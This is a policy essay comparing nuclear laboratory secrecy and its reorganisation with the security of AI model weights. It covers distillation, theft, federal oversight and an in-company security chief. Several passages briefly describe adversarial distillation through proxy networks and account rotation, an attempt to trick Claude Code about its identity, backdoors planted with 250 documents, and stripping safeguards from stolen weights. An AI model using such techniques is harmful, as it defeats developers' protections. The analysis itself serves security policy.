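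Aschenbrenner comes closest to describing the laboratories' experience of stopping work. He warns that a country that prepares too late will have to choose between pressing on with weights it cannot protect and waiting until its security catches up, at the risk of losing its lead. Los Alamos chose to wait in 2004, and parts of it stayed shut for up to ten months, which is as long as the entire American lead over China in AI by 2025 estimates.

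## How nuclear secrets and model weights differ as things to steal

A ten-month shutdown is a small sacrifice to protect a secret that stays valuable for forty years, but a very large one if rivals will have the equivalent within a year anyway. Whether the weapons laboratories' defences are worth copying depends on how long the secret lasts, what else a thief needs to use it, whether the owner would notice a theft, and whether the owner must expose the secret when using it.

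### How long each secret lasts

Warhead designs age slowly, so Restricted Data has no expiry date. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee of passing China the design of the W88, a submarine warhead that entered the US stockpile at the end of the 1980s and is still in service. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and for decades afterwards mostly refurbished old warheads, so someone who stole 1988 files in 2000 got something close to the state of the art. Even a 1945 design would be valuable to a government that had no bomb.

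Model weights lose most of their scarcity within months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index and uses it to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on the index. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher. A spy who stole GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had about eight months before anyone could download something as good.

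Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) used older data and put the general lag at about a year.

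All these figures compare released models. A developer that has not released its best model has a longer lead than the index can measure, and a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal that model.

### What a thief still needs

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union did not test a close copy until August 1949, mainly because it first had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on producing fissile material and only a small part on the design work at Los Alamos. Stealing a warhead design saves a country only some of the design work, which costs far less than producing the material, and its engineers cannot be sure they have copied the design correctly without testing it.

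Stealing model weights saves a thief a larger share of the development cost than stealing nuclear secrets does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, points out that training is the expensive part and that someone who steals the weights skips it.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that China has gained from stealing blueprints but would gain more from the knowledge that turns blueprints into working systems. Someone who stole the plans for the most advanced chip-making machine would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running would take experience that teams of engineers have built up over decades. A warhead design is a blueprint in this sense, whereas model weights are much closer to the finished machine.

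Stolen weights still need chips to run on. Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, but they are easier to get. Companies sell and rent AI chips commercially, no international inspectorate counts them, and a state that wants to steal a frontier model probably has large data centres already. US export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy, but Lohn notes that these firms have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, even while their government pressed them to use domestic ones. How much a shortage of chips matters depends on what the stolen model is for. A hacking unit could do a lot of damage with a few copies, whereas replacing a research staff would take thousands of copies running continuously.

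### Distillation

Nuclear warheads deter an enemy while they sit on submarines and in storage, and nobody outside the programme has to see how they work. A commercial model earns money only by answering customers. A competitor can buy those answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

The distiller sends the stronger model, the teacher, many questions and tasks, and saves the replies. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those replies token by token. In the textbook version, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. A customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher outputs, so they need many more examples to copy a rival's model. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer.

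Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes distillation as well established and often legitimate. It calls distillation campaigns "adversarial" when they rely on fraudulent accounts and deliberately get around a developer's defences.

American complaints about such campaigns grew during 2026. In April Mahmood told a House committee about a memo in which OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". The same month, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo circulated by the White House that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).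 PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it has made their development much faster and cheaper.

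The methods they describe resemble ticket touting more than espionage. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They send requests through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the user is, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a developer blocks one path, software switches to another, and the distillers test the answers in case the developer has started to spoil them. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

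Some of the dates in the agencies' warning conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two models for the updated V3 it released that December, in which case the period in the warning is wrong. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about exactly what each company took, though it does little to weaken the general charge, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each made separately.

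Locking up the weights does not prevent distillation, because a distiller never touches them. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly four gigabytes, well under a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the distiller can collect them through thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers. A limit on outgoing data that stopped a thief from copying the weights would still have to let this text through, or the company could not serve its customers. The agencies' three main recommendations are to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, to make the answers given to suspected distillers less useful for training, and to share intelligence between companies. The weapons laboratories did not need such measures, because they did not sell their warhead designers' answers to the public.

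### What stolen weights add

Even though rivals can learn so much from a model's answers, there is still reason to guard the weights at great expense, because someone who steals them has the whole model at once. A distiller gets only the abilities that its questions happen to bring out, and gets them imperfectly. It also has to spend time and computing power training a student model.

Distillation also requires access to a model's answers. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from general release. Lohn pointed out that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. He said the company's list of thousands of newly found software flaws made the company an even more attractive target. Theft is the only fast way to copy a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

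An attacker who has the weights can also study the model from the inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can look in open-weight models for weaknesses that similar closed models share, and someone with a stolen copy could search for flaws in the same model that the developer's customers use. A thief can also strip out the model's safeguards, but Kratsios warned that distillation can remove them as well, so theft and distillation differ less in this respect than they first appear to.

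Distillation has some advantages over stealing weights. The distiller can repeat it with every new release, while stolen weights start to go out of date immediately. Distillation also carries less legal risk, since it is unclear whether existing US law forbids it. And a government might not fully trust stolen weights. Lohn suggests that China's leaders fear hidden triggers in foreign AI systems, and cites research showing that developers can plant one with as few as 250 documents in the training data.

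### Other ways out of a company

Scientists can carry nuclear designs out of a laboratory in their heads as well as on a disk, and the same is true of the methods for training AI. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still needs | Would locking up the weights stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The whole model, including any unreleased one | Chips to run it | Yes, if the controls hold |
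| Distillation | Part of a released model's ability | A student model and the computing power to train it | No |
| Hiring staff | Training methods and practical judgement | Data, chips and time for a training run | No |
| Reading published work | General methods | The same, plus the details that authors leave out | No |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete model some months behind the best | Chips to run it | No |

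Of these, people's knowledge is the most like a nuclear secret, because it lasts longer than any single model. A researcher who knows why a training run failed, and how the team fixed it, can use that knowledge on later models. Lohn writes that China has tried to bring AI researchers over with inducements, through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and with threats, through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign of coercion abroad. He also blames US policies for driving foreign researchers away. The law on Restricted Data binds weapons designers for life, even after they resign. An AI researcher who resigns can legally take general skills to a competitor, though not the company's trade secrets, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

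AI may make the know-how of experienced staff easier to steal. Lohn expects companies that give work to AI agents to write down much of what those staff used to keep in their heads, because the agents need it in digital form. A hacker could then copy in an afternoon knowledge that once required hiring a whole team. Internal documents and agents' records would become nearly as sensitive as an AI developer's model weights, but most of the controls that RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose focus on protecting the weights.

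Some material gets out by accident. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked, including a routine that Anthropic used to feed misleading data to anyone trying to copy the product. The code contained no model weights, but distillers could have learned from it what to look out for.

Companies also give much away deliberately. Developers publish papers, and some publish models, as OpenAI did when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. A developer cannot take back such a release, because copies remain on private machines even if the hosting sites delete theirs. Chinese companies have become the leading suppliers of open-weight models. Lohn thinks they are competing for users more than for the most capable model, by offering free systems that are good enough for many purposes. If that is right, China's industry has less use for a stolen frontier model than the comparison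 with the bomb suggests, though the country's hackers and intelligence services may still want one.

### What is publicly known about theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's earlier count of at least one leaked leading model doesn't contradict this, because a leak can begin with someone who received the weights legitimately. In 2023, for instance, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy appeared on a public forum. Intruders have also broken into leading AI companies, though no one has shown that they took weights. The report's example is a break-in to Microsoft's email systems.

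In a closer case from October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. The company found that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Yang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and nothing public suggests that the weights belonged to a frontier model.

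Part of the damage came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Attackers compromised the provider on 23 October and used it to reach the machines a day later, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Frontier developers that rent computing are exposed in the same way. The attackers seem to have wanted money more than models. Fireworks linked the break-ins to a wave of crimes in which hackers steal customers' access to AI systems and resell it, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Passwords are more valuable than model weights to hackers who resell access.

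The lack of confirmed thefts from frontier developers is fairly good evidence that criminals and activists haven't stolen a leading model. A gang that stole one would probably demand a ransom or sell copies, and an activist would publish it, so others would soon hear of the theft.

The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier models is only weak evidence that no state has stolen one. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a theft secret, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Nuclear thefts have stayed hidden for years. Fuchs passed on the bomb design in 1945 and confessed in 1950. A Chinese document dated 1988 that contained details of the W88 reached US intelligence only in 1995. Frontier models have been worth stealing for only a few years, so even if a state had taken one in 2024, the public might well not know yet.

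Stolen weights may also give fewer signs of their use. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 left radioactive debris that American aircraft detected within days, whereas a state can run a stolen model in its own data centres without any visible sign. Developers can build identifying patterns into a model's weights or behaviour, which might expose a thief who offered the model to the public, but making these patterns survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem. The developer's best chance of detecting a theft is to notice the copying while it happens. The large size of the files makes this easier, an advantage that no weapons laboratory had.

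The distillation campaigns suggest, indirectly, that the companies running them did not have the weights of Claude or GPT. Companies with the weights would have less reason to buy billions of tokens of answers through a grey market. The campaigns reveal little about whether Chinese intelligence has the weights, because it might not share what it stole with commercial firms.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

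If rivals will catch up in four to seven months, heavy security may lose a developer more of its lead than it protects. Aschenbrenner's own figure of a 10 percent slowdown means losing about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the developer's whole lead over a rival that does not slow down, the controls make up for that loss only if they cut the yearly chance of a theft by 30 percentage points for a four-month lead, 17 points for a seven-month lead, or 10 points for a one-year lead. This rough estimate counts only the lead, not the harm that terrorists or criminals could do with a stolen model, but it shows why controls that slow the whole company are much harder to justify for weights than for warhead designs.

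People who favour strict security reply that months will soon matter much more than they used to, because AI is starting to speed up AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an independent assessment of this acceleration at Anthropic, published in November 2026 by METR, which evaluates AI models.

The trade-off between security and speed changes if the stolen model is what makes its developer faster, because the thief can gain that speed too. A faster pace alone would not change it, since each month lost to security would also set the developer back further. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival and its AI lets it do two months' work in one, while the rival has no such help. After six months, the lead has grown to ten months of ordinary work. A theft at that point would erase the lead and, if the rival had enough chips, let it work at the same faster pace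 from then on.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that the rival has no comparable AI. A rival only four months behind will soon have research assistants nearly as good, whether it trains them itself, distills them or downloads them. The assumption is most plausible for a model that its developer never releases, because rivals can't distill its answers or imitate a public version. Successful defenses against distillation would also make theft more valuable, because the more slowly rivals can learn from a model's answers, the more they would gain by stealing its weights.

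The case for security on the scale of a weapons laboratory's is therefore strongest for a few unreleased models that do AI research, and much weaker for a model that has been in public use for six months. A nuclear laboratory could reasonably guard a 1988 design as closely in 2004 as when it was new. An AI developer would do better to keep its strictest controls for its newest models and relax the controls on each model as rivals catch up, provided the older models are not dangerous in the hands of criminals.

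## Whether reorganising the responsible agency improved security

Reserving the strictest controls for the newest AI models requires someone with the power to impose them. In 1999 the Rudman panel concluded that nobody in the Energy Department effectively had that power over the weapons laboratories. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). This was the most sweeping of the reforms, but it is also the hardest to link to any improvement in security.

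### Three faults in the Energy Department

The panel worked for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The first fault it identified was scattered authority (PFIAB, 1999). Headquarters offices, field offices and the laboratories' managers all had some authority over security, so that "scores claim it, no one has enough to make a difference". The field offices, which sat between Washington and the laboratories, caused the most confusion. Senior officials told the panel that these offices acted as a shadow headquarters and used their political influence to pursue their own priorities in Congress.

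The second fault, a lack of accountability, followed from the first, because people who share a responsibility can each blame another. *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (American Institute of Physics, 1999) reports that Rudman told senators the department had taken 35 months to repair a broken lock on a door that guarded sensitive nuclear information. The transcript of the same hearing, *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (U.S. Senate, 2000), records Senator Jim Bunning's complaint that Congress had received 19 reports on security lapses and that nobody had accepted responsibility. Secretaries rarely stayed long enough to be blamed. The department had had nine in 22 years, and many of them knew little about national security and left the subject to subordinates.

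Third, staff could ignore an order until the person who gave it had left. A task force under Energy Secretary James Watkins drew up security reforms in 1990, but they had almost no effect after the next administration took over. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in 1996, which the department dropped when he left. Rudman had heard that some staff responded to demands for tighter security by saying that they had been there before the reformers and would be there after them.

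The panel's best evidence for this third fault was the handling of Presidential Decision Directive 61, which Clinton signed on 11 February 1998 to overhaul counterintelligence. The new head of counterintelligence, who came from the FBI, started work on 1 April and finished a 90-day study on 1 July, a day after the energy secretary resigned. The next secretary, Bill Richardson, took office in August and sent the White House an action plan in November. The laboratories received their instructions on 4 March 1999, almost 13 months after Clinton signed the directive. PFIAB accepted that some of that time was unavoidable, but some officials had refused to help, saying the plan would not work. The department agreed to polygraph tests only after the president's national security adviser and the director of central intelligence intervened in person.

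The diagnosis explains why known weaknesses lasted so long better than it explains the leak that had caused the alarm. The panel itself reported that key facts about the W88 warhead had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983, and that a spy could have obtained them from many places besides the laboratories. Even a perfectly run Energy Department might not have prevented the loss.

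### The cure and Richardson's objections to it

Rudman's panel wanted to move the weapons work out of the department's ordinary chain of command and into an agency whose single head would report only to the secretary. The agency would stay inside the department, as the National Security Agency (NSA) does within the Defense Department. In *Testimony of The Honorable Warren Rudman* (1999), Rudman told a House committee that his main aim had been a report that would have a lasting effect.

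Richardson disagreed. He thought a new undersecretary would be enough, and early in June 1999 he said he would recommend a veto of any bill that set up a separate agency. He said he feared a "Berlin Wall" between defence work and the rest of science at the laboratories, where many researchers do both. He had also just reorganised the department. In April he assigned each of its 11 field offices to one headquarters office, and in May he announced a single security office for the whole department and a separate inspection office, both reporting to him. A semi-autonomous agency would largely remove the weapons laboratories from the new security office's control, weeks after he had announced it.

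Rudman replied that he had rejected a fully independent agency to protect the laboratories' other science. The panel praised Richardson's energy but doubted that his changes would outlast him, since a new secretary was likely in 2001. The panel had the better argument on that point, because a new secretary could undo Richardson's reorganisation with a memorandum, while undoing one set in law would take an act of Congress.

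Congress passed the law as part of the annual defence bill, which Clinton signed in October 1999. Each main provision addressed one of the faults. Within the department, the new agency's staff and contractors would take orders only from its administrator, or from the secretary acting through the administrator. The administrator would need Senate confirmation, so there would be one identifiable person to question about a failure. The arrangement was set in law, which made it harder for anyone opposed to it to stall until it was dropped.

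The administration still resisted. When Clinton signed the bill, he told Richardson to carry out the administrator's duties himself and allowed department officials to hold parallel posts in the new agency, so in effect the same people would have run the same programmes under two titles. Congress largely prohibited such double appointments the next year, and the first administrator, General John Gordon, took office in mid-2000.

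### What happened after 2000

The new agency had existed for only a few months when Los Alamos lost track of the two hard drives, so it deserves little blame for that. But it had been in charge for years by the time of the 2003 losses, the 2004 false alarm and shutdown, and the 2006 discovery of classified papers in a subcontractor's home.

The reform did give Congress and the secretary someone to hold responsible. In January 2007 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that the agency's administrator, Linton Brooks, would leave, citing continuing security failures. Under the old structure it would have been hard to identify who should lose their job. The dismissal shows that accountability improved, but it doesn't show that secrets were safer.

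The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, looked at Los Alamos twice in 2008. In January, it compiled the laboratory's own incident reports. Between October 2002 and June 2007, Los Alamos had reported 57 incidents, about one a month, that compromised or may have compromised classified information. The Energy Department put 37 of them in its most serious category.

In June, GAO compared the laboratory's plans with the weaknesses inspectors had found earlier. Los Alamos had more than two dozen projects under way to reduce, consolidate and better protect its classified holdings, and GAO thought they addressed many of the physical problems. It also found significant problems that were getting too little attention, and it doubted that the gains would last. Los Alamos had also made improvements after 2004, but they did not prevent the 2006 case. Eight years after the reorganisation,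 NNSA had clear authority, but its office overseeing the laboratory might not have had enough staff, or staff with the right training, to do the job properly.

In 2007 the NNSA's local office surveyed security at Lawrence Livermore and rated all of it satisfactory. Less than a year later, inspectors from a separate Energy Department office tested the laboratory, partly with a mock attack, and gave it their lowest rating for the performance of its guards and for its protection of classified material. GAO described the contrast in a 2009 report and blamed weak self-assessment by the laboratory and weak oversight by the local office. The inspectors who found the problems worked outside the NNSA, in the department whose interference the reform was meant to end.

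The most embarrassing failure was at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that makes weapon parts and stores highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on it and struck it with hammers before a guard confronted them. The Energy Department's inspector general interviewed officials and contractors and examined site records. He found that important cameras had been broken for months and that guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. He also found that one contractor supplied the guards while another maintained the cameras. Federal officials on the site had understood that they were to watch the contractors without intervening.

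The case is a good test of the theory behind the reform, though it shows little about how well the agency guarded designs, because Y-12 is a factory and the activists were not after information. The line of command from Washington to the plant was clearer than it had been in 1999, but two companies still divided the work of securing the plant, and the officials above them held back from intervening.

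Congress then asked a new panel whether the whole structure worked. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The panel read earlier studies, visited sites, heard dozens of witnesses and compared the agency with organisations that manage dangerous technology well, such as the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 2014 it concluded that the semi-autonomous agency, as the government had implemented it, had failed.

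The Augustine-Mies panel thought the separation had created a second headquarters without removing the first. Department offices kept reviewing the agency's work, so the laboratories answered to two sets of overseers, and the secretary remained responsible for nuclear weapons without clear control over them. Overseers checked compliance with detailed rules and paid less attention to whether the work was going well. The panel recommended moving the agency back into the department under a secretary explicitly responsible for nuclear security, and giving the official in charge a term of at least six years, but Congress kept the agency separate.

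Later reviews were more favourable. The National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration spent about four years following the agency's attempts to improve, visiting its sites and talking to staff. In their final report, in 2020, they found that relations between the agency and its laboratories had improved considerably. They still heard many complaints about burdensome oversight, and they urged the agency to collect better evidence on whether its changes worked. Because they examined management in general, their praise is only indirect evidence about security.

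### Why nobody can say how much it helped

None of these reviews measured how many secrets the laboratories lost before and after 2000, because there is no way to count them. The Rudman panel had already written that the damage from past espionage was unknown and might be "unknowable", and that the department's disorder would have let thefts go undetected.

The number of reported incidents can rise even when security improves. Suppose a laboratory has 20 security lapses a year, and its staff notice and report 30 percent of them, or six. If a reform cuts the lapses to 12 and doubles the share that staff notice to 60 percent, the laboratory reports about seven. A manager who punishes people for reporting lapses can make the number fall while security gets worse. False alarms, like the one at Los Alamos in 2004, also make the count less reliable.

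There was no control group either, because Congress moved all three weapons laboratories into the new agency at once. Over the next few years the laboratories also got rid of most of their portable media and screened staff more heavily, and Los Alamos and Livermore got new contractors. An improvement after 2006 could have come from any of these changes. It could also have been luck, since an organisation that reforms after an unusually bad run will probably do better afterwards whatever it changes.

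The closest available comparison is the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which has belonged to the Energy Department and its predecessors throughout. Senator Thad Cochran praised its record at the 1999 hearing and asked that any reorganisation leave it alone. Its director serves an eight-year term and has authority over the Navy and civilian sides of the work. Its record suggests that long tenure and undivided authority can produce good security inside the same department. But the programme has a much narrower job than the weapons laboratories and a single demanding customer, and either difference could explain its success.

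Break-in tests and repair times are more useful evidence than incident counts. Independent testers can try to break in, as the inspectors did at Livermore, and an auditor can measure how long managers take to repair a weakness they know about. A lock left broken for 35 months shows slow repair even if no intruder used the door. AI developers could collect both kinds of evidence about the security of their model weights without waiting for a theft. Repair times would reveal unrepaired flaws like those a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris.

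On the available evidence, the reorganisation made it clearer who was to blame and did not by itself make the laboratories secure.

### Who is responsible for AI in Washington

In 1999 Congress could reorganise a department that already owned the laboratories' secrets. An equivalent reform for AI would first have to give some agency the job of seeing that companies protect their model weights.

Two presidential documents from June 2026 come closest to assigning that job. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models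 are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order mainly concerns what models can do to other people's computers. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it places no security duty on developers. Its requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access to a model, so they protect the model while officials have it. Trump also ruled out reading the section as authority for compulsory licences.

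The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with theft more directly. Trump signed it on 5 June, giving the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to build partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared intelligence on threats, joint test attacks, help with vetting staff, joint security research and better protection for data centres. None of the four officials is in charge, and the agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable".

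The commerce secretary is not among the memorandum's 15 addressees, although the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of the government's longest-standing contacts with developers. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* lists the center's testing partners as Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two under agreements dating from August 2024.

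| Body | Main task relating to frontier developers, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Designates the models that fall under the June order; takes part in testing; shares the task of building security partnerships |
| Treasury | Helps design the access framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA | Helps with the framework and the clearinghouse |
| Defense Department, Energy Department and director of national intelligence | Build security partnerships, together with the NSA |
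| Commerce Department | Tests models under agreements with five developers; advises on the framework through its standards institute |
| White House science adviser and national cyber director | Advise on the framework and on which models it covers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Consults companies and the public; the director of national intelligence leads it |

The deadline for the partnerships fell on 3 October 2026, and little of what the four officials did to meet it is public. Other parts of the programme were running by then. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a voluntary testing scheme was under way in August with the NSA in a key role, although the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint warning about Chinese distillation. It is the clearest public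 example of the kind of help the memorandum describes, since it gives companies intelligence about a specific threat. But the agencies addressed it to everybody, and the NSA is the only one of the three with a part in the partnership clause. It is not publicly clear whether any developer had agreed by October to joint test attacks or government help in guarding its weights.

The framework under the executive order is also confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to know its standards, structure and requirements. In 1999, by contrast, senators had a summary of Directive 61 and a list of dates, so they could compare the directive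 with what the Energy Department had done.

Trump set up a task force rather than an agency. On 4 October, a day after the partnership deadline, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its planned contacts include AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, so protecting model weights can be only a small part of its work. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a bill from members of Congress in both parties that would involve another body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in helping companies resist these attacks.

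The NSA seems to have more influence in practice than the documents suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models.

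He also says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused. Officials could ask the companies to stop the work, but had no established way to make them guard it better.

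Federal responsibility for frontier models is spread across about as many offices as responsibility for laboratory security was in the Energy Department in 1999. But the Energy Department's fault was failing to use the full legal authority it had over its laboratories. In 2026 at least seven federal bodies have some task connected with frontier models, and none has the duty or the power to make sure that a company's weights are safe. Merging their tasks would give companies a single contact and Congress a single official to question, but that official would still have no requirements to enforce.

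If Congress did choose a lead agency, the NSA would be the obvious candidate, but the Federation of American Scientists has already objected. Under the June order, the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments, since they do not depend on developers for money. The proposal concerns tests of what models can do, but the experience at Livermore supports the same division for security. Rudman's argument for putting one official in charge is sound as long as that official does not also assess the results.

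### A security chief inside the company

Putting someone in charge of security is the part of the 1999 reform that would transfer best to a private company. A developer's chief executive can give a security chief authority over the research and product teams within a day, without needing Congress to act.

The security chief would need real authority to address the Rudman panel's three complaints. The chief would decide who may access the weights and which machines may hold them, including cloud suppliers' machines, so that no research manager could grant an exception. The chief would also be personally accountable for known weaknesses that go unfixed for too long. A team that objected to a decision could appeal to the chief executive but could not ignore it.

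The companies have agreed to part of this. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The last three layers would suit securing model weights very well, because they separate the people who run the controls from the people who inspect them and report problems to directors who do not manage the product.

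The accord's controls, however, concern what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. Mascellino does not list theft of the weights among the risks. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

The laboratories' history contains a serious argument against a powerful security chief. In the fall of 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a commission on science and security. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre recalls that he had expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and the department's harsh response to them, but found that the vitality of research at some of the country's best laboratories was in danger. His commission wanted laboratory directors to have full responsibility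 for security as well as science. It rejected a separate security budget controlled by someone else, because it thought the person who runs the work should also control the money for securing it.

Hamre's point applies to AI developers. If security belongs to a separate department, researchers may come to treat it as somebody else's problem and look for ways around it. A security chief who gets no credit for a successful model also has little reason to approve anything risky. But giving the decision to a research director whose standing depends on beating a rival by a few months creates the opposite incentive, and the Rudman panel had found that security suffered when managers ranked it below what they saw as their real work.

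A narrow veto would meet both concerns reasonably well. Research and product heads would fund security and answer for it in their own teams, while the security chief could block a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, such as copying weights to a new site, giving a new group direct access to them or opening a new connection to the machines that hold them. Most of the staff's daily work would never reach the security chief, and for the few decisions that did, a delay of a day or two would do much less harm than a mistake.

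Such a veto works only if the chief executive respects it. An executive who wants to launch a product next week can overrule or replace the security chief without anyone outside the company knowing. The laboratories had a version of this problem in their rapid turnover of secretaries. The Augustine-Mies panel proposed a long fixed term for the official in charge, which companies could easily copy. Although the rules would be harder to keep once somebody wanted to break them, a board could appoint the security chief for several years, require its own consent to a dismissal, and receive a written record each time the chief executive overrules a veto.

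## What can oblige a private company to accept such controls

A board that limits its chief executive's power over security can remove the limit at its next meeting. The contractor at Los Alamos could not relax its rules on its own, because the government owned the secrets, paid for the work and could hire another contractor. AI developers own their weights and earn most of their money from customers other than the government, so the government needs another way to make them accept strict controls.

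### The government's hold over a laboratory contractor

The University of California looked after warhead designs that belonged to the government. It had no right to publish them, sell them or decide that they needed less protection, and its contract required it to follow the Energy Department's rules for handling them.

Individuals also risk prison under the Atomic Energy Act. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can get a life sentence, and someone who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will cause such injury can get ten years. These penalties apply to everyone, not just contractors' employees. Zhang and Henderson add in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the attorney general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act.

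The university, as contractor, stood to lose only a little money. The government reimbursed its allowable costs and paid a fee, part of it guaranteed and part dependent on performance. According to GAO's *Mission Support Challenges Remain at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004), the Los Alamos fee for fiscal year 2003 was $3.5 million guaranteed and up to $5.2 million for performance, on a budget of $1.65 billion. The worst possible review would therefore have cost the university about 0.3 percent of the laboratory's budget.

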